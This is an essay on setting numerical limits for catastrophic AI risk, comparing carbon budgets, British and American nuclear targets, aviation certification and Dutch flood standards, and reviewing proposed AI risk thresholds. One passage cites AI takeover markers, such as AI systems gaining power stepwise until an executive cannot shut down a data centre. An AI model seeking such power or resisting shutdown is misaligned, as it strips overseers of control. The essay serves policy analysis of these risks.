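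If reviewers measure a new model's added risk against models already on the market, they can miss how the increases add up. Suppose developers release ten models in a row, and each raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the one before. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees a small increase each time and approves all ten, which together raise the risk by about 1 percentage point.

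The total grows even faster if the figures are yearly risks from weights that stay public. With one release a year, the risk is 0.1% in the first year, 0.2% in the second, 0.3% in the third and 0.4% in the fourth. These add up to 1%, which uses up the fifty-year budget in four years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls the practice a slippery slope for open weights in particular.

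*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends scaling the checks on open models to their distance from the best closed ones. Models ahead of the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while models well behind it would get simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. This directs scarce evaluators to the models most likely to pose new dangers. But the frontier advances, so a model that gets simplified evaluation this year may be more capable than one that got the most intensive evaluation two years ago. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm a model could do later.

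A fixed baseline would solve much of this. A state could compare every model with a world without AI assistance, or with the models available on a particular date, and keep a running total. California's example of search engines would work as the baseline if regulators kept it fixed. The state could then use marginal risk to judge whether blocking one release helps, and the total to see how much risk it has allowed.

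### Where the comparison breaks down

Because climate harm is a matter of degree, the 1.5°C target remains relevant even if the world overshoots it, as the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2024) argues. A country that exceeds its carbon budget by 10% does a little more damage, whereas a state that runs a 2% risk of extinction instead of 1% will see no damage 98 times out of 100. Seeing no damage doesn't show whether the state's limit was too loose or a developer broke it, so the state has to check the risk beforehand.

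This contrast is sharpest for extinction, which can happen only once. A state can count accidents that kill 50 people and tighten its rules in response. But even the largest harms may build up over time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a sudden, decisive catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller disruptions that gradually crosses critical thresholds. The AI Futures Project says it is hard to tell when a takeover has occurred, because AI systems would probably gain power in many steps. Its suggested markers range from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre to more than a billion deaths. A limit tied to an early marker would give people some chance to react, but an early marker would be harder to agree on.

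Carbon budgets and limits on extinction risk also differ in whether failure can be repaired. After an overshoot, governments can try to limit how far warming exceeds 1.5°C and return to safe levels as quickly as possible. Social Europe's *The 1.5C target for global heating must prevail* urges them to do so, though people would still have suffered in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord told Fitch in an interview about his book *The Precipice* that after an existential catastrophe there is no next time in which to do better. A carbon budget with a one-in-three chance of failure is tolerable partly because failure leaves something to save, so a state can't apply the same percentage to extinction.

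Dividing the total is also harder. Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned proposal, applies the familiar rules for dividing carbon to AI. A company that runs 20% of AI computing power could receive 20% of the risk budget, which rewards incumbents. Giving every system the same amount ignores differences in what the systems can do. Companies could also trade their allowances. Countries have the same kinds of dispute over carbon, and governments could settle the AI disputes in the same imperfect ways.

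Tonnes of carbon from different countries always add up, but risks from different developers may not. If ten developers each run a 1% risk of catastrophe, the sum is 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% if the risks are independent, and could be as low as 1% if all ten would fail together because they share the same flawed training method. Adding the figures is therefore cautious, provided that each one is right. They may all be too low if assessors looked at each company in isolation, because rivals push one another to hurry and their systems may interact. Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts risk from all the companies collectively, while most discussion concerns the procedures of individual firms. A cap per company also lets the total grow as companies join. If three companies have equal caps, a fourth raises the total by a third, whereas under a fixed budget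 everyone's share would shrink.

### What carries over

The parts of a carbon budget that carry over best to AI are those that force a government to be explicit. A government can state which harm it wants to limit, over what period, and what probability of that harm it accepts. It can count total risk from a fixed baseline, include the models already in circulation, and publish the rule for dividing the total among developers. None of this requires AI to behave like CO2, and it would reveal when a policy allows many small increases in risk without adding them up.

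AI has no counterpart to the calculation that converts a temperature limit into a total for emissions. The Swiss government could take a world total from the IPCC and argue about its share, but no scientific body can tell a state how much computing power or hacking skill corresponds to a 1% chance of catastrophe. For now, a state can limit something measurable, with an uncertain effect on the danger, or limit the danger itself and rely on assessors to judge whether a company has kept to the limit.

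## How nuclear power, aviation and flood protection use numerical risk targets

For decades, regulators of nuclear power stations, airliners and flood defences have limited risk directly, using numerical targets for the probability of death or disaster. The table gives the main figures.

| Field | Main figure | Who chose it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industry | At most a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for a member of the public | The safety regulator | Policy guideline |
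| American nuclear reactors | Core damage at most once in 10,000 years of running one reactor | The nuclear regulator | Policy goal |
| Airliners | Each catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours | British regulators, for Concorde | Guidance on meeting a binding rule |
| Dutch flood defences | At most a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death by flooding | Government and parliament | Statute |

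### The British scheme

The British figures originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its chair, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, publish its thinking on risk. HSE responded in 1988 with a paper on how much risk from nuclear power stations people should tolerate, and revised it in 1992. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to other industries.

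The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three regions by the yearly chance of death. A risk is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear it for the sake of wider society. Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable for everyone. In between it is tolerable, which HSE takes to mean that people will live with the risk in return for some benefit, as long as it is properly controlled.

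HSE justified the lower line by comparing it with other risks. Averaged over a lifetime, people run a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra 1 in a million adds very little, and many people accept an equal or greater risk when they use gas or fly. HSE gave less support for the upper lines. They reflected international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, and HSE admitted that they "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better.

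A limit on each person's risk does little to prevent disasters, since a plant can threaten a whole town while adding only slightly to any one resident's yearly risk. HSE therefore added a criterion that an accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political judgement about Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations stood close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE warned that this national benchmark might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

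The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is stricter than HSE. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) sets an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for the combined frequency of all accidents at a site that could kill 100 or more people, and an objective of 1 in 10 million. If the tolerable frequency halves whenever the death toll doubles, HSE's criterion implies 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths, ten times ONR's upper level.

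### ALARP in practice

Of these British figures, only the limits on radiation doses are law. The legal duty, under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty applies at every level of risk, even below 1 in a million.

The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. An operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as grossly disproportionate. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten, a figure suggested in evidence at the Sizewell inquiry.

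Suppose a new cooling system would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Over 40 years it would prevent 0.02 deaths on average. If the operator values each death averted at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000, and with a factor of ten the operator would have to install the system at any price up to £400,000. (A real calculation would also include evacuation and contaminated land.)

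This arithmetic is often unnecessary. ONR looks first for "relevant good practice", meaning standards it already recognises as satisfying the law, and then asks what more the operator could reasonably do. HSE also expects good practice whatever the risk estimate. It wrote its figures to explain its own decisions, but companies have widely adopted them. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how companies use them.

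If a nuclear plant's risk exceeds the upper level set by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), ONR treats this as a strong sign that the operator hasn't done enough, and considers shutting the plant or restricting its work. The plant can keep operating only if the operator shows that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term, and ONR then wants a plan for cutting the risk as soon as possible. Some stores of hazardous material can't be switched off, so an order to stop would not make them safer.

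Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally advises planners to refuse a significant new housing development near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk of death above 10 in a million a year. That is a tenth of the risk it would tolerate for the public in general. The limit is stricter because avoiding the risk costs less when the homes have not yet been built.

### The American safety goals

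The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals on the risks that people living near a reactor already face. It issued trial goals in 1983 and a final policy statement in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of a prompt accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to local people's risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000 of dying in an accident and about 1 in 500 of dying from cancer, so the goals allow added yearly risks of roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects safety standards from many fields, regulators still use those 1980s baselines.

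No one can observe such small additions to the death rate, so the NRC uses two stand-ins that engineers can calculate for a particular plant. The first is core damage frequency, the yearly chance that the fuel overheats and is badly damaged, which has a benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The second is the yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material, which has a benchmark of 1 in 100,000. The same post lists France, Finland, Russia and Canada as ten times stricter on core damage.

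Engineers calculate core damage frequency by probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate from operating records how often each happens. They then draw an event tree of the possible sequences after each event, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works. To find the chance that a system fails, they draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works down to the parts that could cause it. The probabilities of two faults roughly add if either would cause the failure, and multiply if both are needed and the faults are independent. Engineers add the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core to get the core damage frequency.

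Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. Each of its two diesel generators fails to start 1 time in 100, and a last backup pump fails 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of core damage from this path of 1 in 2 million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both generators during the power cut, the figure rises to about 1 in 180,000. The estimate therefore depends more on the chance of a shared cause than on the failure rates of the individual generators.

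The American figures are goals, so an operator doesn't break the law merely because an assessment puts its plant above 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC uses core damage frequency to decide how much attention a problem deserves. It grades inspection findings by how much each raised the chance of core damage, from green (less than 1 in a million a year) to red (more than 1 in 10,000 a year). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the NRC as an exception because it uses thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate, whereas companies in most industries compare a risk estimate with a threshold before making a decision.

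### The new American rule

The United States recently came close to making its safety goals binding. Part 53, a new set of regulations, is an alternative to the existing licensing rules that can also cover reactors that don't use ordinary water (NRC, 2026). An earlier draft by NRC staff included the 0.1% health goals among several performance standards. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, objected that the permitted extra risk is so small that normal variation in the background risk would hide it. When officials presented the final rule in March 2026, they listed the health goals among the proposals they had changed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

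The final rule took effect on 29 April 2026, and its risk requirement contains no number. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an applicant must use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that are acceptable to the NRC, and the applicant proposes both. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) quotes the NRC as saying that the objectives "do not constitute a real-time requirement", so an operator wouldn't have to prove day to day that it meets them. The NRC (2026) has drafted guidance on which metrics and objectives its staff would accept, and took comments on it until 21 September.

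The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called the requirement, then still a proposal, a departure from how the NRC had used such metrics. The requirement makes companies state a figure but doesn't set its value, much like the narrow reading of the Swiss climate judgment, under which a state must quantify its emissions by a method of its choice. But a reactor company can't get a licence until an outside body accepts its figure, whereas Switzerland only has to persuade the Committee of Ministers, which can't stop it emitting.

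### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known risk target, one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, came from a rough estimate of the accident rate and a guess at the number of such conditions. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it to British regulators' work on standards for Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators thought that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and attributed about 10% of these to the aircraft's own systems, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total.

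"Catastrophic" here means causing several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and the FAA counts two deaths as several. The binding American rule requires every such failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that could result from a single failure. The one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the FAA's guidance, which has no legal force, and manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply. A result up to three times worse than that figure can still pass, but a result that meets it isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA adds that the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

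Manufacturers reach such small numbers by multiplying the probabilities of separate faults. If a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second fault occurs once in a million flight hours, the chance of both is one in a billion per hour. This calculation holds only if no single cause can produce both faults, so manufacturers also have to look for fires, leaks and maintenance errors that might. If a manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA, the agency doesn't certify the design. If a danger emerges later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

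### Why software has no failure rate

Fault trees suit parts that wear out or break at a known rate. A software error instead sits in the code until particular inputs trigger it, and then it can affect every aircraft and backup computer that runs the same code. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can list all their states or run enough tests.

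Aircraft manufacturers show how carefully they developed their software. The FAA recognises the standard DO-178C, which assigns software to a level according to the worst thing its failure could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures and has 71 objectives, Level D is for minor ones and has 26, and Level E is for software that doesn't affect safety and has none. The objectives include tracing every piece of code back to a requirement. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the developers must do much of the checking. DO-178C states that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate.

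The FAA also considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots and mechanics. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, manufacturers may assume in their safety analysis that the crew will respond correctly. This assumption failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Congress then ordered improvements, and in its 2024 circular the FAA tells manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. Preventing those crashes required questioning how serious the failure could be, rather than a better estimate of component failure.

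### Dutch flood defences

The Netherlands adopted a numerical flood protection standard after a flood in February 1953 killed about 1,800 people in the south-west of the country. A government committee compared the cost of higher dikes around central Holland with the flood damage they would prevent, and its analysis led to a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. According to ENW, the Dutch expert network on flood protection, this was the probability of a water level that the dikes had to withstand safely, while the flood probability the committee had calculated was 1 in 125,000.

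Older flood standards, which set the water level a dike had to withstand, covered only part of the danger, because dikes can fail well below that level. In a process called piping, water seeps under a dike, carries sand away and undermines it. Along one stretch of the Meuse, dikes that protect about 420,000 people were supposed to withstand a water level expected once in 1,250 years. When engineers analysed how the dikes might fail, they estimated a chance of flooding of more than 1 in 100 a year, mainly because of piping.

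The current standards start from the risk to a person. Under a law that the lower house of parliament passed in 2016, nobody living behind a main flood defence should have a yearly risk of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000, as Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016) reported. Engineers convert this into a requirement for dikes:

maximum chance of a flood = 1 in 100,000 ÷ (chance of dying in a flood × share of people not evacuated)

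In a large, deep polder (an area of low-lying land surrounded by dikes), about 1% of the people caught in a flood would die. If nobody could leave in time, the dikes could fail at most once in 1,000 years. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, about 10% would die, so the limit would be once in 10,000 years. Both limits hold a person's risk of dying in a flood to about 1 in 100,000 per year. Evacuating 90% of the people would allow the dikes to fail ten times as often at the same risk. This calculation turns a tolerated risk of death into a failure rate that engineers can design for, much as the warming caused by each tonne of CO2 is used to turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget. Engineers can check the death and evacuation rates against past floods and evacuation studies.

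The basic level of protection determined the standard for about a third of the 234 stretches of dike. Elsewhere, a cost-benefit analysis that valued a life at €6.7 million justified a stricter standard, and six stretches got tighter standards because a flood there could kill unusually many people. The limits range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million a year. Each limit applies to every year separately, so safer years can't offset a more dangerous one. ENW calls the standards the result of a political process that drew on these calculations.

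Unlike the British and American figures, the Dutch ones are statutory. The Water Act set them from 2017, and the basic level was to move into the Environment and Planning Act, according to PreventionWeb. Each stretch of dike has a legal maximum chance of flooding and a stricter alert value. If a periodic assessment finds that the chance of flooding has passed the alert value, the responsible minister must be told, and the dike meets one of the conditions for subsidised reinforcement. The alert value is stricter so that there is time to rebuild the dike before it reaches the legal maximum. Many dikes didn't meet the standards when the standards became law. The target date for the basic level of protection is 2050, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*, which gave the state more than three decades to comply. The law also requires a review of the standards every 12 years.

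### Estimates that went wrong

In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, prepared by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power stations. Based on two American reactors, it estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to its public summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as falling meteorites were.

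The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low, but that its stated margins of error were much too small. The group criticised the weak data and the treatment of human behaviour and of failures with a shared cause, but it judged the method sound and recommended using it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

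Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so it had described this kind of accident fairly well, even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one in 4,000 reactor-years, five times the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000. Including smaller accidents in which some fuel melted would raise the count. Since a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, it is fairer to count three accidents, or about one in 7,000 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate, one accident would be expected over that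 period, with about an 8% chance of three or more. At the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, two would be expected, and three or more would be unsurprising. The record is therefore evidence against the 1975 estimate, but it is not conclusive, partly because Chernobyl was a Soviet design quite unlike the reactors in the study.

Fukushima also showed that multiplying the failure rates of individual backup generators misses the risk that one event disables several of them. The plant's defences assumed a tsunami of less than 6 metres. The one that struck was around 14 metres high at the plant and flooded most of the generators together, much like the flood in the example above.

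Risk estimates differed most widely for the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lowest. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. It later reassessed the earliest flights and put their risk at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers' estimates were probably too low for those flights.

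The managers' estimate was biased in a way that a bigger margin of error would not cover, because an organisation that wants to launch has a reason to believe an estimate that allows it. They had argued that a spacecraft with people on board must be reliable, and had treated each flight that survived damage to its rubber seals as evidence that the damage was safe.

### What made the numbers workable

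Regulators got useful numbers where engineers could break a danger into parts that each had a record. Pump failures and river levels close to the top of a dike, for example, both occur often enough to count. Where there was no such record, regulators mostly did not use probabilities. Aviation regulators don't assign them to software or human error, and ONR judges security threats qualitatively because an "intelligent adversary" plans ahead, unlike a failing component. These exceptions cover much of what people fear from frontier AI, because it is software that an attacker could misuse.

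These fields also rarely relied on the numbers alone. An airliner must survive any single failure, however low its estimated probability. ONR expects a safety case to rest on several independent arguments, so that the others still hold if one estimate is wrong. It also expects risk assessments to identify a plant's weak points as well as compare its total risk with a target. The 1975 study was useful in this way too, since it identified the right kind of accident even though its estimate of the total risk was wrong, or at least far too certain.

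An outside regulator also had to accept the calculation and could refuse a licence or certificate. NASA had no such regulator for the Shuttle. After the 737 MAX crashes showed that the FAA had accepted too much from Boeing, Congress changed what manufacturers had to document.

Finally, regulators had accidents to learn from and time to act on them. British regulators derived a figure for Concorde from a rough accident rate and an assumed 100 failure conditions. The FAA says it has kept that figure because aircraft built to fail safely, and checked with both numbers and judgement, have proved acceptably safe over decades of service.

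## How small a probability of AI catastrophe would be acceptable

Dutch engineers know how strong to make a dike because parliament has decided how much risk of death from flooding to tolerate. No parliament has set such a limit for frontier AI, and the figures researchers have suggested differ by a factor of millions. They differ partly because researchers disagree about how much risk AI's benefits justify, and partly because a probability alone, such as "1%" or "one in a million", leaves out most of the information needed to define a limit.

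### What an AI risk target has to specify

A risk target is a stated maximum probability of a defined harm over a defined period, and it becomes a risk limit when it is binding. For AI, it also has to specify whose systems it covers and whether it counts the effect of safeguards. A complete target might require that there be less than a 1 in 5,000 chance in any year that all frontier AI systems together, with their safeguards in place, cause an event that kills more than a million people worldwide.

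Changing any part of a risk target changes how strict it is. A government could limit the chance of deaths, or the chance of a dangerous event such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues note that the chance of the event is usually easier to estimate. But a tolerable level is harder to choose, because it depends on how often such events lead to deaths.

Choosing the time period is similarly difficult. Twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A limit on harm within a year of a model's release would not count an attack that the model helped someone begin in 2027 and carry out in 2029. A regulator could instead count all the harm that follows from a year's decisions, whenever it happens, but assessors would then have to forecast much further ahead.

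A limit for one model has to be stricter than a limit for the whole sector. If the sector may run a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, and five developers each release four models a year, equal shares would give each developer 1 in 25,000 and each model 1 in 100,000. Applying the sector's limit to each model would allow twenty times the intended risk. Regulators of American rocket launches also had to decide how to divide a risk limit. They had set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 expected casualties per million launches, and in 2016 they replaced them with one limit of 100 per million for all three. The total hardly changed, but a company whose rocket released little toxic gas could now accept more risk from debris.

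Safeguards can greatly change a model's estimated risk. Suppose a model would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a mass killing if anyone could use it freely. If its developer's safeguards remove 99% of that risk, 1 in 100,000 remains. If they remove only 90%, 1 in 10,000 remains. A limit on risk after safeguards gives developers a reason to build good ones, but whether a model meets the limit then depends on an estimate of how well they work. Sixteen companies took this approach in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

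Finally, a target needs a rule for which harms count as caused by the model. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues think this test alone would include too many harms, and suggest that a limit could cover only harm that comes directly from developing or using the model. The limit would then include an attack carried out with the model's help, but not hardship among workers the model displaced.

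### Risk thresholds as advice

In June 2024 Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published the first full treatment of risk thresholds for frontier AI. They proposed using compute thresholds only to identify models that need a closer look, and capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards. They argued that risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for decisions if anyone could estimate the risk reliably.

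They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator allows a new model to add at most another 1 in 1,000, which means the model may at most double each group's chance. Experts then look for the test score at which a model's help would double that chance. This score becomes the capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards.

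A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. Measuring every danger in the same unit also exposes inconsistencies, such as a company unknowingly tolerating ten times more risk from hacking than from biology.

But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* ends with this worry about regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make companies split them up. For example, one assessor could judge the chance that an attacker obtains the ingredients, and another the chance that the attacker releases the weapon. Splitting the estimate makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total, because each sees only one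 step.

Because the estimates are so unreliable, they advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might require a company to tell its board or the regulator, or to commission further tests, and the regulator might have a veto. A company could also keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggested was too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible advice for a careful company, but a reckless one could use it to ignore any estimate it disliked.

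Since 2024, capability thresholds have spread much faster than risk thresholds. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, three companies had published policies containing capability thresholds, and regulators had not yet used such thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union had announced they would define their own thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit ended without any. Specialists at a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured numerical estimates for risks that can be modelled numerically, and systematic qualitative modelling for the rest. According to Ziosi and colleagues, decisions about which AI risks to accept still relied mostly on capability thresholds in 2026.

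### The figures people have proposed

The best-known figure comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In testimony in December 2025, reported by PC Gamer, he put the extinction risk that people would accept at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". According to the columnist Koch's account of his reasoning, people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. For extinction they might accept 1 in 100 million, which is similar to the risk from an asteroid. Developers would have to show that the risk of losing control was below the limit before releasing a product.

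The nuclear half of this argument poorly describes what people have accepted. The American benchmark for core damage is a hundred times laxer than one in a million, and the world's actual record is worse than the benchmark. The problem with the asteroid comparison is that nobody chose that risk. An AI limit equal to it would add as much danger as asteroids already pose. Under an American rule, a reactor may add at most 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. If a state applied that rule to AI and took the asteroid figure as the existing risk, the limit would be 1 in 100 billion a year.

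Russell's limit of a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction per year is less extreme than it looks. With 8.2 billion people alive, it means 82 expected deaths a year, compared with about 150 from commercial flying. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, European building standards aim for a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 10 million for a concert hall, which is ten times higher than Russell's limit.

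Some heads of AI companies put the risk at closer to one in ten. People usually give such estimates for the total chance, not for a single year. Spread evenly over fifty years, 10% is about 0.2% a year, or some 200,000 times the annual risk Russell thinks people would accept. Comparing the 10% directly with his figure gives a ratio of ten million, which overstates the gap.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About half said they would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer, and 80% said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

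These answers are not very consistent. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying should not be content with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and if half the respondents refuse a 1% risk for large benefits, up to half may be willing to take it. Few people have a settled probability in mind, and their answers depend partly on the question. The survey is much better evidence that Australians want more caution than that they want any particular limit on risk.

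Economic models give higher figures for acceptable risk. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, would accept a one-off risk of 0.28%. The AI Futures Project's figure of 40% is much higher, but the group doesn't call it tolerable.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, deliberately does not propose an acceptable probability. It defines intolerable risks broadly, including severe inequality and economic loss as well as mass death, and recommends wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. It argues that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes give a very broad range of plausible values and can't by themselves show where to draw a line. This is a fair objection to deriving a limit from an estimate, but it matters less when people choose a limit directly, since they can decide how much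 risk they would tolerate before anyone knows how much there is.

### The British limits applied to extinction

The British safety regulator limits a member of the public's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 a year. If a state applied that limit to human extinction by AI, each of 8.2 billion people would face a risk within the limit, but the expected number of deaths would be 820,000 a year. Noetel estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous as commercial flying, which would mean about 600,000 deaths a year, and compares this to five airliners crashing every day. The British limit, applied this way, would permit more expected deaths than those 600,000.

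The same regulator's criterion for an accident that could kill 50 people, at most once in 5,000 years at any one site, gives a far stricter answer. If the tolerable frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the calculation for extinction is:

1 in 5,000 × (50 ÷ 8.2 billion) = 1 in 820 billion

This limit is about 1 in a trillion a year, equivalent to one expected death a century. Two figures from the same regulator therefore give limits that differ by a factor of 82 million.

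Both calculations apply the regulator's rules far beyond their intended use. The regulator wrote the limit of 1 in 10,000 for people near a plant or a railway, where one person's risk is mostly independent of another's. It wrote the 50-death criterion for a single industrial site, but AI as a whole is more like an industry. If AI were compared with an industry of a thousand sites, each running at the criterion, the equivalent limit for extinction would be about 1 in a billion a year, a thousand times laxer than the limit based on one site.

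| Maximum chance | Period | Harm | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% | Until AI far outperforms experts | Irreversible AI takeover | AI Futures Project, on what the United States could achieve alone |
| 0.28% | One-off | Extinction | *The Economics of p(doom)*, weighing growth against extinction |
| 1 in 10,000 | Each year | Extinction | British limit for one member of the public |
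| 1 in 100 million | Each year | Extinction | Russell, on what people would accept |
| 1 in 820 billion | Each year | Extinction | British 50-death criterion, in inverse proportion |
| 1 in 7 × 10²² | Each year | Extinction | Dutch nuclear rule, extended |

### Why the answers differ so widely

The last row of the table comes from the Dutch nuclear industry, whose rule Koessler and colleagues use to illustrate aversion to large accidents. Under this rule, the tolerable probability falls a hundredfold when the death toll rises tenfold. Someone who thinks one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than a thousand accidents with one death each may find this reasonable for reactor accidents. For extinction, the rule gives a probability so small that no test could confirm it. The tolerable probability therefore depends heavily on the regulator's attitude to large accidents, and countries already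 differ on it. For an event that kills 1,000 people, British regulators of dangerous goods in transport consider a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, while Swiss regulators of industrial installations and tunnels set the limit at 1 in a billion.

Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in setting a limit. One is between harm and benefits, and AI's possible benefits are unusually large. Suppose AI would give everyone twenty more years of life, as in the Australian survey, and that people now have forty years left on average. Someone who cared only about their own life expectancy would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to a third, since a two-thirds chance of sixty years is worth the same as forty years for certain. Yet half the Australians refused a 1% risk. Some may have doubted the benefits, but others probably cared about their children or people not yet born,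 whose lives the calculation leaves out. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will accept far less risk.

Other industries have found benefits hard to quantify even at a small scale. Maritime regulators used company revenue as a proxy for benefits. They took the ratio of deaths to revenue in aviation, which has a good safety record, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

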